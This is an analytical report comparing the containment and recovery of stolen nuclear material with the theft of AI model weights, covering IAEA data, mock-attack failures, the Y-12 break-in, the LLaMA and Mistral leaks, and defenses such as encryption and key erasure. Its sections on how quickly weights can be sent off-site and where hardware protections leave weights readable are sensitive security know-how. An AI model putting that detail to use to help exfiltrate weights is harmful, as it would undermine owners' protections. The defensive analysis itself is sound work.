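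Few of the incidents resemble the Luch theft. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reported that only 14% of them involved nuclear material, and that 359, or nearly 8%, were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use. In another 24%, the intent was unclear. Nobody has reported a seizure of kilogram quantities of weapons-usable material since 1994. By the end of 2018, the IAEA had recorded 33 incidents with highly enriched uranium and four with plutonium, excluding smoke detectors and other small devices. Eighteen of the 33 uranium incidents had no link to trafficking, and some of that uranium had turned up in scrap metal.

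Yearly totals don't reliably show whether the problem is getting worse. Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributed the rise to late reports of older incidents. The number of participating countries has also grown to 145, from the 69 that *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* counted in the early 2000s.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the material has not been recovered in more than 59% of thefts during transport, or roughly 240 of about 400 cases. This figure needs careful interpretation because most reported thefts and losses involve radioactive sources used in industry or medicine, rather than material such as plutonium. Thieves may take these sources for their scrap value or only because they were in a stolen van.

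The IAEA ranks radioactive sources from Category 1, which can kill within minutes, to Category 5, the weakest. Its 2019 fact sheet described the recovery rate for the three most dangerous categories as high and credited the authorities' efforts. Most incidents involving the two weakest categories had no follow-up report confirming a recovery, so the source may still be missing or its recovery may not have been reported. The 2024 figures, as summarized by JAEA, fit this pattern. Of 20 thefts that year, 18 involved the two weakest categories, and ten of those sources were still missing. The authorities had recovered the sources from the other two thefts.

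This record doesn't apply to highly enriched uranium. Dangerous industrial sources emit strong radiation, so the ones the authorities most want back are the easiest to detect. Highly enriched uranium is dangerous because someone could build a nuclear weapon with it, but it emits little radiation and is therefore harder to detect.

A recovery rate for weapons-usable material also can't be calculated from seizures, because seizure records omit thefts that nobody noticed. If thieves had stolen such material ten times, and police had seized it four times while the other six thefts went unnoticed, the records would show four thefts and four recoveries. They would show the same if only four thefts had ever happened. The IAEA's latest fact sheet, as reported by Physics Today, acknowledges this gap and treats the number of successful sales as unknown.

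A full count of the world's stock wouldn't reliably show how much has been stolen either. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimated that stock at about 1,810 tonnes: 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. An error of 0.1% would be 1.8 tonnes, more than a thousand times what Smirnov took.

### Why recovery is still worth planning

Even with such poor odds, recovery deserves some of the money a site could spend on fences, because stolen uranium or plutonium is a physical object that can be in only one place. If the police seize it, the thief no longer has it, whereas someone who steals a file can keep other copies. Scientists can also recognize the material, so searchers who reach the right building can confirm that they have found it.

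The thief usually needs time as well. To plan its inspections, the IAEA assumes that turning plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon parts takes about seven to ten days. It assumes one to three weeks for pure oxides and similar compounds, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment. The IAEA also assumes that the equipment and people are already in place, so most thieves would take longer. These figures don't cover scattering the material, which could take much less time.

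The time available to recover stolen material depends on when the owner discovers the theft. If an alarm reveals the theft of uranium metal in the first minute, searchers have at least a week by the IAEA's figures. If a stock-take reveals it 30 days later, they may be looking for a weapon. Spending on seals, surveillance and more frequent counts could therefore aid recovery more than spending on extra search teams. It would also make theft by employees harder.

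## How well have these strategies held up in tests and real intrusions?

Most evidence on whether guards can stop an armed attack comes from mock attacks called force-on-force exercises, in which guards defend their own site against a team playing the attackers and referees decide who wins. Real intrusions are much rarer, and the three people who broke into the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee in 2012 were protesters who wanted to be found.

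### How a mock attack works

A mock attack on a power plant takes weeks to set up. As NRC staff describe it, inspectors spend a week at the site, touring it, studying its defence plan and talking through possible attacks. They write scenarios to probe for weak points, and the attack team works out the details. The company then sees the scenario so that it can prepare the referees and anything the exercise must simulate. It has two weeks to object to anything it considers unrealistic. In the second week on site, the two sides fight with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that records hits, while a separate group of guards protects the real plant.

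The nuclear industry manages the two attack teams. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, runs one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra run the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both to limit the conflict of interest.

The Department of Energy draws many of its mock attackers from its own guards. Under the *Composite Adversary Team Program Manual* (2025), from DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, officers from different sites and federal agents from the department's transport branch train every year alongside a small full-time staff. They practise sabotage and theft, including escaping with what they steal. According to the office's *Engagement Simulation Systems Support Program* (2025), its simulated-weapons programme dates from 1992, and a death in training in 1995 led DOE to recognize that it needed a safe way to imitate weapons.

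Each exercise needs a rule for when the attackers have won. At a power plant, they win when they have simulated destroying or disabling everything in the chosen target set. The NRC has rated an exercise effective if the guards prevent that, marginal if they prevent it only after losing part of the set, and ineffective if they fail to prevent it. It has rated an exercise indeterminate if a fault in the exercise makes the result impossible to judge.

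Whether guards at a site that holds plutonium or enriched uranium win a mock attack depends on what they are supposed to prevent. Suppose the attackers enter a vault at minute 6 and leave it with the material at minute 8, and guards defeat them all at the gate at minute 11. The guards won if the site's strategy is containment, because the material never left the site, but if the strategy is denial of access, they lost when the attackers entered the vault at minute 6.

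Guards at a containment site could therefore win more exercises than equally good guards at a denial site. The two kinds of exercise also test different skills. If referees at a denial site stop the exercise when attackers reach the vault, nobody learns whether the reserve could have retaken it. A containment exercise has to continue while the attackers try to escape, and the result may depend on the rules for how they can leave.

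### The failures that POGO reported

Those rules apparently mattered at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant near Denver that still held tonnes of plutonium. POGO's 2001 report *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* described a test in which Navy SEALs "stole" enough plutonium for several weapons and escaped, with guards discovering the SEALs only as they were leaving. According to POGO's sources, the site's managers barred the SEALs from leaving the way they had come in for the next two tests, and the guards won both.

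Exercises at Rocky Flats between 1998 and 2000 exposed another problem with scoring. When an emergency alarm emptied the building, guards "shot" employees, referees and one another as people came out. The guards counted these exercises as successes because they had "killed" all the attackers. A containment plan has to stop attackers from leaving with the evacuees, but guards can score well by shooting everyone if simulated evacuee deaths don't count against them.

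In a 1997 exercise at Los Alamos, a US Army team left with more highly enriched uranium than one person could carry. The guards had trained for months, and dozens of computer simulations had predicted they would win, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by POGO. Denial is meant to keep attackers from reaching such material, but in October 2000 mock attackers at the same site reached reactor fuel that, according to POGO, they could have used to cause a nuclear detonation.

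POGO claimed that guards failed more than 50% of the time, citing people who had run the tests, and said the exact number was classified. More than a dozen insiders had contacted the group, and many contributors stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They were in a position to know, but outsiders can't check how many tests the figure covers or how difficult they were. Testers look for weaknesses, so a failure rate from their hardest scenarios would overstate how often guards would lose to an ordinary attack.

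POGO's summary also reported that the guards who escort nuclear shipments lost six of seven exercises in December 1998. According to the DOE memo it quoted, these were computer simulations of two worst-case scenarios, not live exercises. The results were still bad, as the guards lost all three runs of one scenario and three of the four runs of the other.

POGO's account gives only fragments of the department's side. DOE argued that the 1997 attack at Los Alamos was unfair, and officials complained that the threat policy required them to defend against a terrorist "about thirteen feet in height". DOE's own oversight team judged security at Rocky Flats in January 1998 adequate, but only narrowly. After the October 2000 test, NNSA's head, John Gordon, wrote to the Los Alamos director that the test had revealed "several significant weaknesses". He thought changes in strategy could fix them without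 much extra cost, and threatened to suspend all work at the site until they were fixed. POGO acknowledged that DOE had since addressed the particular vulnerabilities it described.

DOE disputed the fairness of one test, but one of its most senior officials confirmed the main finding of another. This is good evidence that particular sites had serious failures around 2000. It doesn't establish the 50% figure, and it is weak evidence of how well DOE's guards perform today.

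### What the NRC's results show

The NRC publishes counts of its inspection results but withholds the details. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 18 force-on-force inspections in 2025, 17 at power plants and one at a Category I fuel plant. These included 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC cancelled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding.

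Eight exercises from 2018 to 2025 were ineffective, with never more than two in a year. The NRC rated each one green, its lowest significance rating, even though the mock attackers had succeeded. A green finding requires no further action from the agency once the company has corrected the problem.

These results are much better than POGO's figure for DOE, but the two aren't comparable. They come from different decades and mostly from different kinds of site, and the NRC's scenarios may be easier or harder than DOE's were. The NRC's sample is also small. If the 33 exercises were independent trials of similar sites, two losses would be consistent with a true failure rate from about 1% to 20%.

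There is even less evidence about any one plant. The NRC usually tested each plant twice every three years. Guards who would lose one attack in five would still win both exercises 64% of the time, so a weak plant could easily pass every exercise for years.

In February 2026, NRC staff argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) for keeping two exercises per inspection, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners rejected this part of the plan. Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC leads one exercise at each plant in the current three-year cycle, and its inspectors observe another that the company runs. From 2029, inspectors will observe one company-run exercise, and the NRC will no longer lead any.

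The NRC has relied on three safeguards against conflicts of interest: an independent attack team, standard laser equipment, and scenarios written by its own inspectors. None of these applies to the company-run exercises it observes. The commissioners told staff to look for problems that might arise from giving up the NRC's equipment and attack teams. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target, and that companies' knowledge of their own plants would make the scenarios more realistic. That may be true, but companies could also use that knowledge to avoid scenarios they would rather not face.

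The commissioners also agreed to stop labeling exercises effective or ineffective. The staff had argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that pauses and simulations could distort the outcome. The annual report to Congress will no longer contain formal outcomes, so the public will lose its only regular measure of how often the guards fail, although guards may well learn more from ungraded exercises. The staff also planned to cap the number of threat features in a scenario and to stop live testing of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, so a run of wins would be weaker evidence than it was under the old rules.

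The NRC's June 2026 proposal, which would also loosen other security rules for power plants, would reduce how much individual guards must practice. Each guard would have to take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year, and each plant would have to run two smaller tactical drills a year instead of four. Every plant would still have to run at least one full exercise a year.

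The agency reasons that plants have mature training programmes and that full exercises use the most resources. It also expects the rest of a plant's programme to detect any decline in guards' performance. Recent good results give this argument some support, but the guards who achieved them trained under the yearly rule, so the results can't show how well guards would do with a third as many exercises.

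### The intrusion at Y-12

Y-12, which processes and stores uranium for the US weapons programme, planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012 and was reputed to be one of the country's most secure facilities. Early on 28 July 2012, three people cut through three fences around the building that stores its highly enriched uranium, defaced the building and beat on the wall with a hammer. They were Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli (Oak Ridge Today, 2012), one of whom was an 82-year-old nun (POGO, *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle*).

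According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the alarms worked, but the guards responded slowly. They knew immediately that several alarms had gone off at the building but did not promptly send anyone to look. The inquiry does not give the response time in minutes. The intruders had cut all three fences by the time guards saw them.

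An officer inside the building, right beside the point of entry, checked the fences with a movable camera, which the rules did not permit for this purpose. The camera showed the intruders breaking through, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning.

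The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle for a short time, talking to a supervisor on a mobile phone. He told investigators that he hadn't noticed the intruders until they walked up and surrendered. He then let them wander and take things out of their backpacks without drawing his weapon. A supervisor finally secured the scene. The site then locked down its protected area, sent out tactical teams and armoured vehicles, and searched for other intruders.

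Equipment failures made the guards' mistakes more likely. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was also broken. Nobody knew for how long, because routine tests checked only that the device was sending a signal. Y-12 had not classed its cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait. In the meantime, the site relied on sending officers to check alarms in person. A senior NNSA security official told the inspectors that relying too much on such substitutes, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent.

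Managers had also reduced the site's margin for error. NNSA had dropped an extra barrier from the design of the building, which was finished in 2008, and officials disagreed about whether it did so to save money or because of the building's strength. Under pressure to cut costs, the guard contractor had ended nightly patrols inside the area and reduced roving patrols. One company managed the alarms and cameras, and another managed the guards.

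Federal officials at the site and the contractor received a daily report on the backlog of broken equipment, but neither had worked out how far the failures together weakened security. The federal officials said they could not press for repairs under NNSA's oversight system as long as substitutes were in place. Federal assessments still rated the site highly, based largely on the contractors' self-assessments. A review in May 2012 had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system.

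### When guards don't believe the alarm

That review may have been right about the sensors, but detection also depends on the person who judges the alarm. In the earlier example, where the probability of detection was 0.84, that person recognized a real attack 90% of the time. If that person recognized only 10% of real attacks, the probability would fall to 0.09. Even if the guards always arrived in time and won, they would stop only about one attack in eleven.

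Extra fences help less in this situation than they seem to. If guards judged each alarm independently, three alarms that each had a 0.09 probability of detection would give a combined probability of about 0.25. But guards who have learned to distrust the system may dismiss all three for the same reason, in which case the second and third alarms add almost nothing.

Officers can easily learn to distrust alarms. A site with 20 false alarms a day would have 7,300 a year, and an officer who silenced them all without looking would be right every time. Checking each one for two minutes would take 40 minutes a day, which is little work compared with staffing a force of armed guards who never leave their posts.

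Ignored alarms hurt denial most because it depends on guards acting on an early alarm. At a containment site, a missing container or a search at the gate might still reveal a theft before the thieves get out. But the SEALs' escape from Rocky Flats suggests that guards who first notice thieves at the fence may be too late to stop them.

The intruders at Y-12 reached the building's wall and worked there undisturbed, and an armed team could have used that time to prepare for the guards. The guards would arguably have passed a narrow test of denial, since nobody got into the building. But the intruders didn't try to enter, so the break-in doesn't show whether an armed team could have reached the uranium.

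### What changed at Y-12

The site reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and began repairs, but one repaired camera failed again within days. It also worked to reduce false alarms and began adding barriers around the building. The guard contractor cancelled its plan to cut 70 jobs. NNSA put the guards under the company that ran the rest of the site, and told that company to explain why it should keep its contract.

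POGO objected that only one guard had lost his job, and said he was the one who had apprehended the intruders. The Inspector General was much more critical of the first officer's conduct, but also found failures at every level, from the alarm posts to federal oversight, that firing one guard would not have fixed. These included broken cameras and alarms that guards did not trust.

Some problems persisted. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report* describes how, soon after the break-in, an inspector at Y-12 found a copy of the next day's knowledge test for guards in a guard official's patrol vehicle. Federal officials had to rewrite the test. According to the report, the email circulating the test had asked for comments on the questions without giving detailed instructions to keep them secret. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* cites the Inspector General's finding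 that the site had spent more than $50 million on its security system without developing the method NNSA required for managing and integrating it.

### What mock attacks leave untested

The central failure at Y-12 would be hard to reproduce in a force-on-force exercise. Guards in an exercise know an attack is coming, so they have good reason to believe the first alarm. The exercise can test whether they reach their positions and shoot well, but not whether they would take an alarm seriously after months of false ones.

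Advance notice can also let guards cheat. In early 1999, the guards who escort nuclear shipments won an exercise staged for senior officials from Washington. A soldier playing an attacker saw that a guard he had "shot" was holding an outline of the attack plan, according to POGO. In a 2004 report, the Inspector General found that two guards at Y-12 had seen computer simulations of four test scenarios beforehand. The inspectors also heard of improper conduct in tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

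Safety rules and the choice of mock attackers make the exercises harder for guards than a real attack in some ways and easier in others. Referees have to decide what simulated explosives would have done, and they may have to pause the fight. Mock attackers don't risk their lives, so they may be bolder than real ones, and many of them know from their own jobs how guards think. But real attackers might strike in bad weather, which could slow the guards or obscure their cameras' view. The NRC canceled two exercises in 2025 because of bad weather.

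There is no public record of a large armed team attacking a US site with Category I material, so nobody can check whether guards who win exercises would also win real fights. The lack of recorded attacks may mean that the guards deter attackers, or that nobody capable has wanted to try. Public results also can't show whether denial or containment works better, because the NRC's plant exercises all concern sabotage and POGO's examples include failures of both strategies.

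Mock attacks are better at finding faults than at measuring how safe a site is. An attack that succeeds reveals at least one way to defeat the guards, but guards who stop one attack might still lose to another, or to the same one on a different day. NRC staff say exercises still uncover weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in written plans, and that some exercises have led plants to change how guards move so they don't shoot one another.

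Small surprise tests could fill part of the gap. In one at Rocky Flats in the early 1990s, federal inspectors got a pistol through a secured entrance, according to POGO's sources. Sending a mock intruder to test an alarm by surprise is more dangerous, because the guards have loaded weapons and may believe the intruder is real. A site can safely set off a sensor without sending anyone to the fence, and time how long the guards take to check it.

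## Can stolen model weights be contained or recovered like stolen uranium?

Guards can sometimes stop stolen model weights from leaving a building. But once a usable copy is outside, the owner can't recover the weights the way police can recover uranium, because the thief may have kept another copy.

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, stored in files like any other data. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. In a study of how to protect weights, the US research organization RAND (2024) put the size of leading models in the terabytes and expected it to grow. To run a model, a company loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips. A large model may need several chips for a single copy, and a company with many customers runs many copies at once. RAND also advises companies to back up their weights regularly, so there are several copies to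 guard even before a theft.

The size of the files helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report from IAPS, describes weights as "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and because such a large file is harder to move unnoticed. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, while the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. However, a drive that stores several terabytes fits in a pocket, while the thieves in the research-reactor example had to carry more than 50 kg of fuel.

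### Four differences from uranium

Stolen uranium is hard to recover, but its properties make recovery possible. Model weights differ from uranium in four ways that affect a search.

| | Stolen uranium | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What searchers must find | A fixed quantity, which the thief can divide but not multiply | Every copy, and there may be any number |
| What the owner is missing | The material | Nothing, unless the thief also took or deleted the original |
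| What a detector can pick up | Radiation, though it is weak | Nothing, because a drive looks the same whatever is on it |
| Time before the thief can use it | At least a week for metal, by the IAEA's assumptions | As long as it takes to load the files onto suitable computers |

The number of copies makes the biggest difference. Suppose police have a 0.9 chance of finding any given copy. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding every copy is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, when there are five and 0.12 when there are twenty. One raid might turn up all twenty, but a single copy in a country that refuses to cooperate could reduce the chance of finding them all to almost nothing. Partial recovery is also worth much less than with uranium. Finding half of a stolen stock of uranium halves what the thief has, but a thief left with one of twenty copies still has the complete model.

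The owner may also not know that the weights have been stolen. Under its 2026 security order, DOE accounts for enriched uranium by the gram, and each site must be able to list all the nuclear material in its accounts on request. Such a count can reveal a theft, even if slowly. Counting weight files would not reveal that a thief had copied them, because the originals would still be in place. The owner has to look for signs of copying, such as records of who opened a file or how much data left the network, and a capable thief may have tampered with those records.

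### Over a network, on a device, or with the machine

A thief who sends a copy over a network may never come near the site, so the guards may have nobody to trap. The owner can contain only the data, and only during the transfer. If the owner cuts the connection halfway through, the thief has half a file, which may be useless. If the transfer was nearly complete, a skilled thief might be able to repair the gap. The transfer may finish before any guard hears about the theft, and by then it is too late to contain it.

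A thief who copies the weights onto a drive has to get the drive out of the building, so containment can work much as it does at a uranium store. Suppose an intruder finishes copying at minute 10, guards close every exit at minute 12, and they find the drive at minute 40. The theft has failed if nobody left between minutes 10 and 12 and the intruder had no way to send the data out. Only the first condition would matter for uranium, because it can't be sent electronically.

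Guards can't use a detector to find out what is on a drive. In its 1997 draft, DOE addressed this in its more sensitive areas by barring people from bringing in their own phones, computers, recording equipment or storage media without permission. Where a site enforces such a rule, guards can stop someone for carrying an unapproved drive, whatever is on it.

The theft of equipment that contains encrypted weights most closely resembles the theft of uranium. The machines are bulky, their absence is obvious, and guards can chase the thieves. The thieves can't read the weights without the key, so the police also have time to search. If the owner has its own copy of the weights under a different key, then instead of searching it can destroy every copy of the key to the stolen data, which should make that data useless even if nobody finds it.

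This works only if the thief doesn't already have the key. A machine running a model may also have readable weights in its memory, so encrypting the stored files isn't enough by itself. If the thief copies the encrypted data before the police arrive, recovering the machines doesn't end the risk while the old key still exists.

### What a recovered drive proves

If police seize a drive weeks after a theft, they can examine it for signs that somebody copied it. Suppose there is an even chance that the thief made a second copy, and an examination would detect the copying 60% of the time. If the examiners find nothing, the chance that a second copy exists falls from 0.5 to 0.29 (0.2 divided by 0.7). Few owners would stop looking for a second copy at that point. An owner who recovered stolen plutonium, by contrast, could weigh it and know how much was still missing.

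Los Alamos National Laboratory had this problem in 2000, when two hard drives went missing from a vault. They belonged to NEST, the emergency team that searches for stolen nuclear material, and contained information that could have helped a hostile country design a nuclear weapon. Baker and Hamilton reviewed the incident for the President in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000). Staff noticed on 7 May that the drives were gone, but the laboratory's senior managers didn't hear about it until 1 June. On 16 June both drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the division's security perimeter. Nobody could account for them for about six weeks, and possibly for five months.

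The laboratory physically recovered both drives, and the FBI confirmed that they were the right ones. But according to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000), the laboratory's director acknowledged that any of the 26 team members with unrestricted access to the vault could have taken the drives home and copied them without anyone knowing. Baker and Hamilton could not tell how much damage had occurred, if any, because they did not know what had happened to the drives while they were missing. IT World Canada reported that the FBI closed its investigation after seven months without finding evidence that the information was compromised or determining who was responsible.

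Baker and Hamilton's remedies were mostly meant to guard against future losses. They wanted the laboratories to consider encrypting the data on such drives, tracking the drives with bar codes, and using disks that could destroy themselves. Encryption is the most useful of these for an owner of weights, because it still protects the data after the drive is gone. Bar codes only help someone notice that a drive is missing. POGO's *Another Computer Hard Drive is Missing at Los Alamos* describes a later loss at the same laboratory, after it had introduced bar codes and sign-out sheets. Staff eventually found the drive's container but not the drive.

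### How DOE guards its secrets

DOE's 1997 draft relied on detecting or deterring the disclosure and removal of classified matter, not on recapturing it. Armed guards still had to respond within 15 minutes to an alarm at a vault with Top Secret documents, and within 30 minutes to alarms at some stores of Secret ones. If they found an unattended safe open, they had to secure it, and someone had to check the contents by the next working day, or at once if there was any sign of a compromise.

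An intruder can easily photograph a document in fifteen minutes, so its secrecy has to depend mostly on the lock rather than on the guards' arrival. The draft came close to this position in its rules for classified objects too large or awkward for an ordinary safe. If a site relied on patrols to protect them, it had to consider making the interval between patrols shorter than the time an intruder would need to get in, or to get away with the object. Analysts apply the same timeline reasoning to a vault, with access itself as one of the deadlines.

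Under the 2026 order, each site develops its own strategy for protecting classified information. The order counts an incident as a "violation" if loss or compromise has occurred or is suspected, and contractors must report both known and suspected compromises. This is a sensible rule for anything a thief can copy, because the owner may never be able to confirm the theft.

The precedent supports keeping thieves away from weights, but it is an imperfect fit. Someone who has read a secret plan can carry it past any exit search in their head, whereas nobody can memorize two terabytes of numbers. Containment is therefore more promising for weights than for most secrets, until the first copy gets out.

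### Meta's attempt to take LLaMA down

The best-known attempt to take back leaked weights involved LLaMA, a language model from Meta. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the model on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan.

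The link led to a torrent, a kind of download in which people fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers. CyberScoop reported that it spread quickly and that the model was soon available through several torrents. Since everyone who downloads a torrent can also supply it to others, Meta had no single server to shut down.

Meta could do more about ordinary websites. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, where programmers share code, about a repository that it accused of hosting the model or helping people to download it. In response, GitHub took down the whole network of 403 related repositories.

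The affected user contested the takedown with a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company restores material 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice unless the copyright owner goes to court. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reported that GitHub restored the user's material and that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. By June, members of a U.S. Senate (2023) subcommittee were asking Meta how it was responding to the model's "unrestrained availability".

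Meta may not have tried very hard to contain the leak. It had always meant to share LLaMA with outside researchers, and it stood by that approach after the leak in a statement quoted in VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It later released most of its models openly. A company that believed its weights were dangerous would presumably have gone to court, and might have involved the police, so the case is weak evidence about what the most determined owner could achieve. But a court order against GitHub would not have stopped the torrents or deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

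### Later cases

In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy was quantised, or shrunk by storing each number less precisely. It also had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognize its model. A watermark is the nearest thing weights have to uranium's radiation, but the owner must find the copy before checking for one. RAND counted at least one leading model of its time, and arguably two, as "irreversibly leaked", citing reports on LLaMA and this Mistral model.

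Unauthorized use of a model is easier to contain than theft of its weights. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic had limited to 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its vendors' systems. The group reportedly still had access at the time. If outsiders are only using a model that runs on someone else's machines, the owner can shut them out once it finds how they got in, but it can't stop them from using a copy on their own machines.

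### Making a theft less harmful

Even if nobody can recover the weights, the owner and governments may be able to limit what a thief gains from them, much as DOE planned to limit the damage from sabotage that guards failed to prevent. RAND considered this kind of planning important for weights but did not cover it in its 2024 study.

One argument is that stolen weights lose their value as newer models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, and with the price of computing unchanged, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $50 million to match after eight months and $12.5 million after two years, so rivals and the public would catch up with the thief. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable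 to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that researchers say models with freely available weights are helping China close the gap with the United States.

This argument is good for commercial advantage but weaker for misuse, because a stolen model doesn't become less capable when a better one appears. If it could help an attacker find software flaws on the day of the theft, it can still do so two years later, although defenders with newer models may have fixed many of those flaws by then. Old models can also be surprisingly good. According to The Decoder, the one that Mistral lost matched or beat the company's strongest open model in most early tests. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so a thief with enough resources could use an ageing model to help build a better one.

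The thief also needs computers. A terabyte-sized model won't run on a laptop, and running thousands of copies would take something like a data centre. This could keep petty criminals from using the largest models, and it gives governments something physical to watch. But modest use is cheap. RAND estimated that running a model of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. At half a cent, $1,000 would pay for 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. Training GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million. A foreign government that stole weights would probably have the computers already. A shortage of computers works a little like containment because it limits how much the thief can do with the model, but only until the thief finds more machines.

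Lawsuits and legal notices work best against people who operate openly, and they do not affect a thief who uses stolen weights in secret. A company that built a product on stolen weights would risk losing it in court, and large hosting sites respond to legal notices. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that an open-source project removed models derived from Meta's after a legal notice in 2026, but only from the repositories it controlled. That case was a licence dispute rather than a theft.

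Diplomacy might persuade a government that had stolen weights not to use them in certain ways, or not to pass them on. Such an agreement would be useful, particularly if the government also feared that others would misuse the model. The government might even agree to delete its copies. But inspectors who watched it erase a drive could confirm only that the drive was empty. They couldn't tell whether other copies remained, because there is no known missing quantity to account for, as there is with stolen uranium.

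## Which response strategy fits a site that holds model weights?

Owners can't reliably get back every copy of stolen weights, so they have to stop the first usable copy from leaving. Analysts can time a theft of weights much as they time an attack on a vault, but the theft succeeds when a usable copy gets out, even if the thief is still in the building or never entered it.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

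A thief using a network has finished once the copying is done, and the time this takes depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection. A byte is 8 bits, so:

transfer time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

US rules for rooms that hold closely guarded intelligence require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the material is accessible outside approved containers, and within 15 minutes if staff have locked it away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, adopts these deadlines. The table shows how much of a 1-terabyte model could leave the site within these deadlines.

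| Speed of the connection | Time to send 1 terabyte | Sent in 5 minutes | Sent in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 375 gigabytes | All of it |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 3.75 gigabytes | 11 gigabytes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.04 gigabytes | 0.11 gigabytes |

The 5-minute deadline seems the closer match because a running model's weights are in the machines' memory rather than locked in a safe. On the fastest connection, a thief could copy out the whole model before guards who took 15 minutes arrived.

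An earlier alarm gives guards more time. Suppose intruders set off a door alarm at minute 0 and start copying readable weights at minute 4. On the fastest connection they would finish at about minute 17, so guards who need 15 minutes would arrive two minutes before that. But the intruders would finish sending out a model half the size before minute 11. If they instead copied that smaller model onto a drive at the same speed and needed four more minutes to leave, guards would have until nearly minute 15 to close the exits. Containment gives guards those four extra minutes only if the intruders cannot send the data out.

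Ordinary data centres may respond more slowly. Oracle sets a 15-minute response target for the areas it occupies, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2023) requires a response in under 60 minutes. In 60 minutes, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 4.5 terabytes. A thief working from another country sets off no door alarm, so the owner needs protection that doesn't depend on guards.

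### Encryption and where it stops

A thief needs both the encrypted weights and the key, so the owner can defeat the theft by protecting either one, much as guards at a power plant need to save only one item in each target set. If attackers reach the storage servers while the guards are an hour away, the attackers get only encrypted files, which they can't read without the key.

This works only if the key is stored somewhere else. Under the draft standard, each AI chip that handles protected weights would keep its keys in a part of the hardware that the host computer can't read. The draft also calls for two people to authorize sensitive operations on the weights, and suggests dividing secret information between them so that neither can act alone.

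Encryption is weakest while the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Anthropic, using an industry definition, explains that it protects data in use by doing the calculation in a separate hardware environment that can prove what it is running. But the security company Irregular points out that the weights are still readable inside that environment.

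Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers exclude physical attacks from those they say they defend against. The protection may therefore work against someone who has taken over the host computer but fail against someone with tools and physical access to it. Thiergart and colleagues want chip makers to protect the processing cores and memory from tampering too, but such features take years to design.

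### Erasing the keys

A chip that detects tampering could automatically erase its keys, which engineers call zeroization. The draft standard lists erasing sensitive data as one possible response to tampering. Erasure works no matter how late the guards arrive, provided the chip detects the tampering before the attackers have the key or the readable weights.

The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a mistaken erasure stops 10,000 chips for four hours while staff check the site and reload the model. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $120,000, and after a few such losses managers might turn the system off. A door alarm could instead trigger a milder response, such as cutting the outgoing connection. If two false alarms a week each cut it for five minutes, the site would lose about 0.1% of its connection time. The owner could then reserve erasure for signs that somebody had opened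 a machine.

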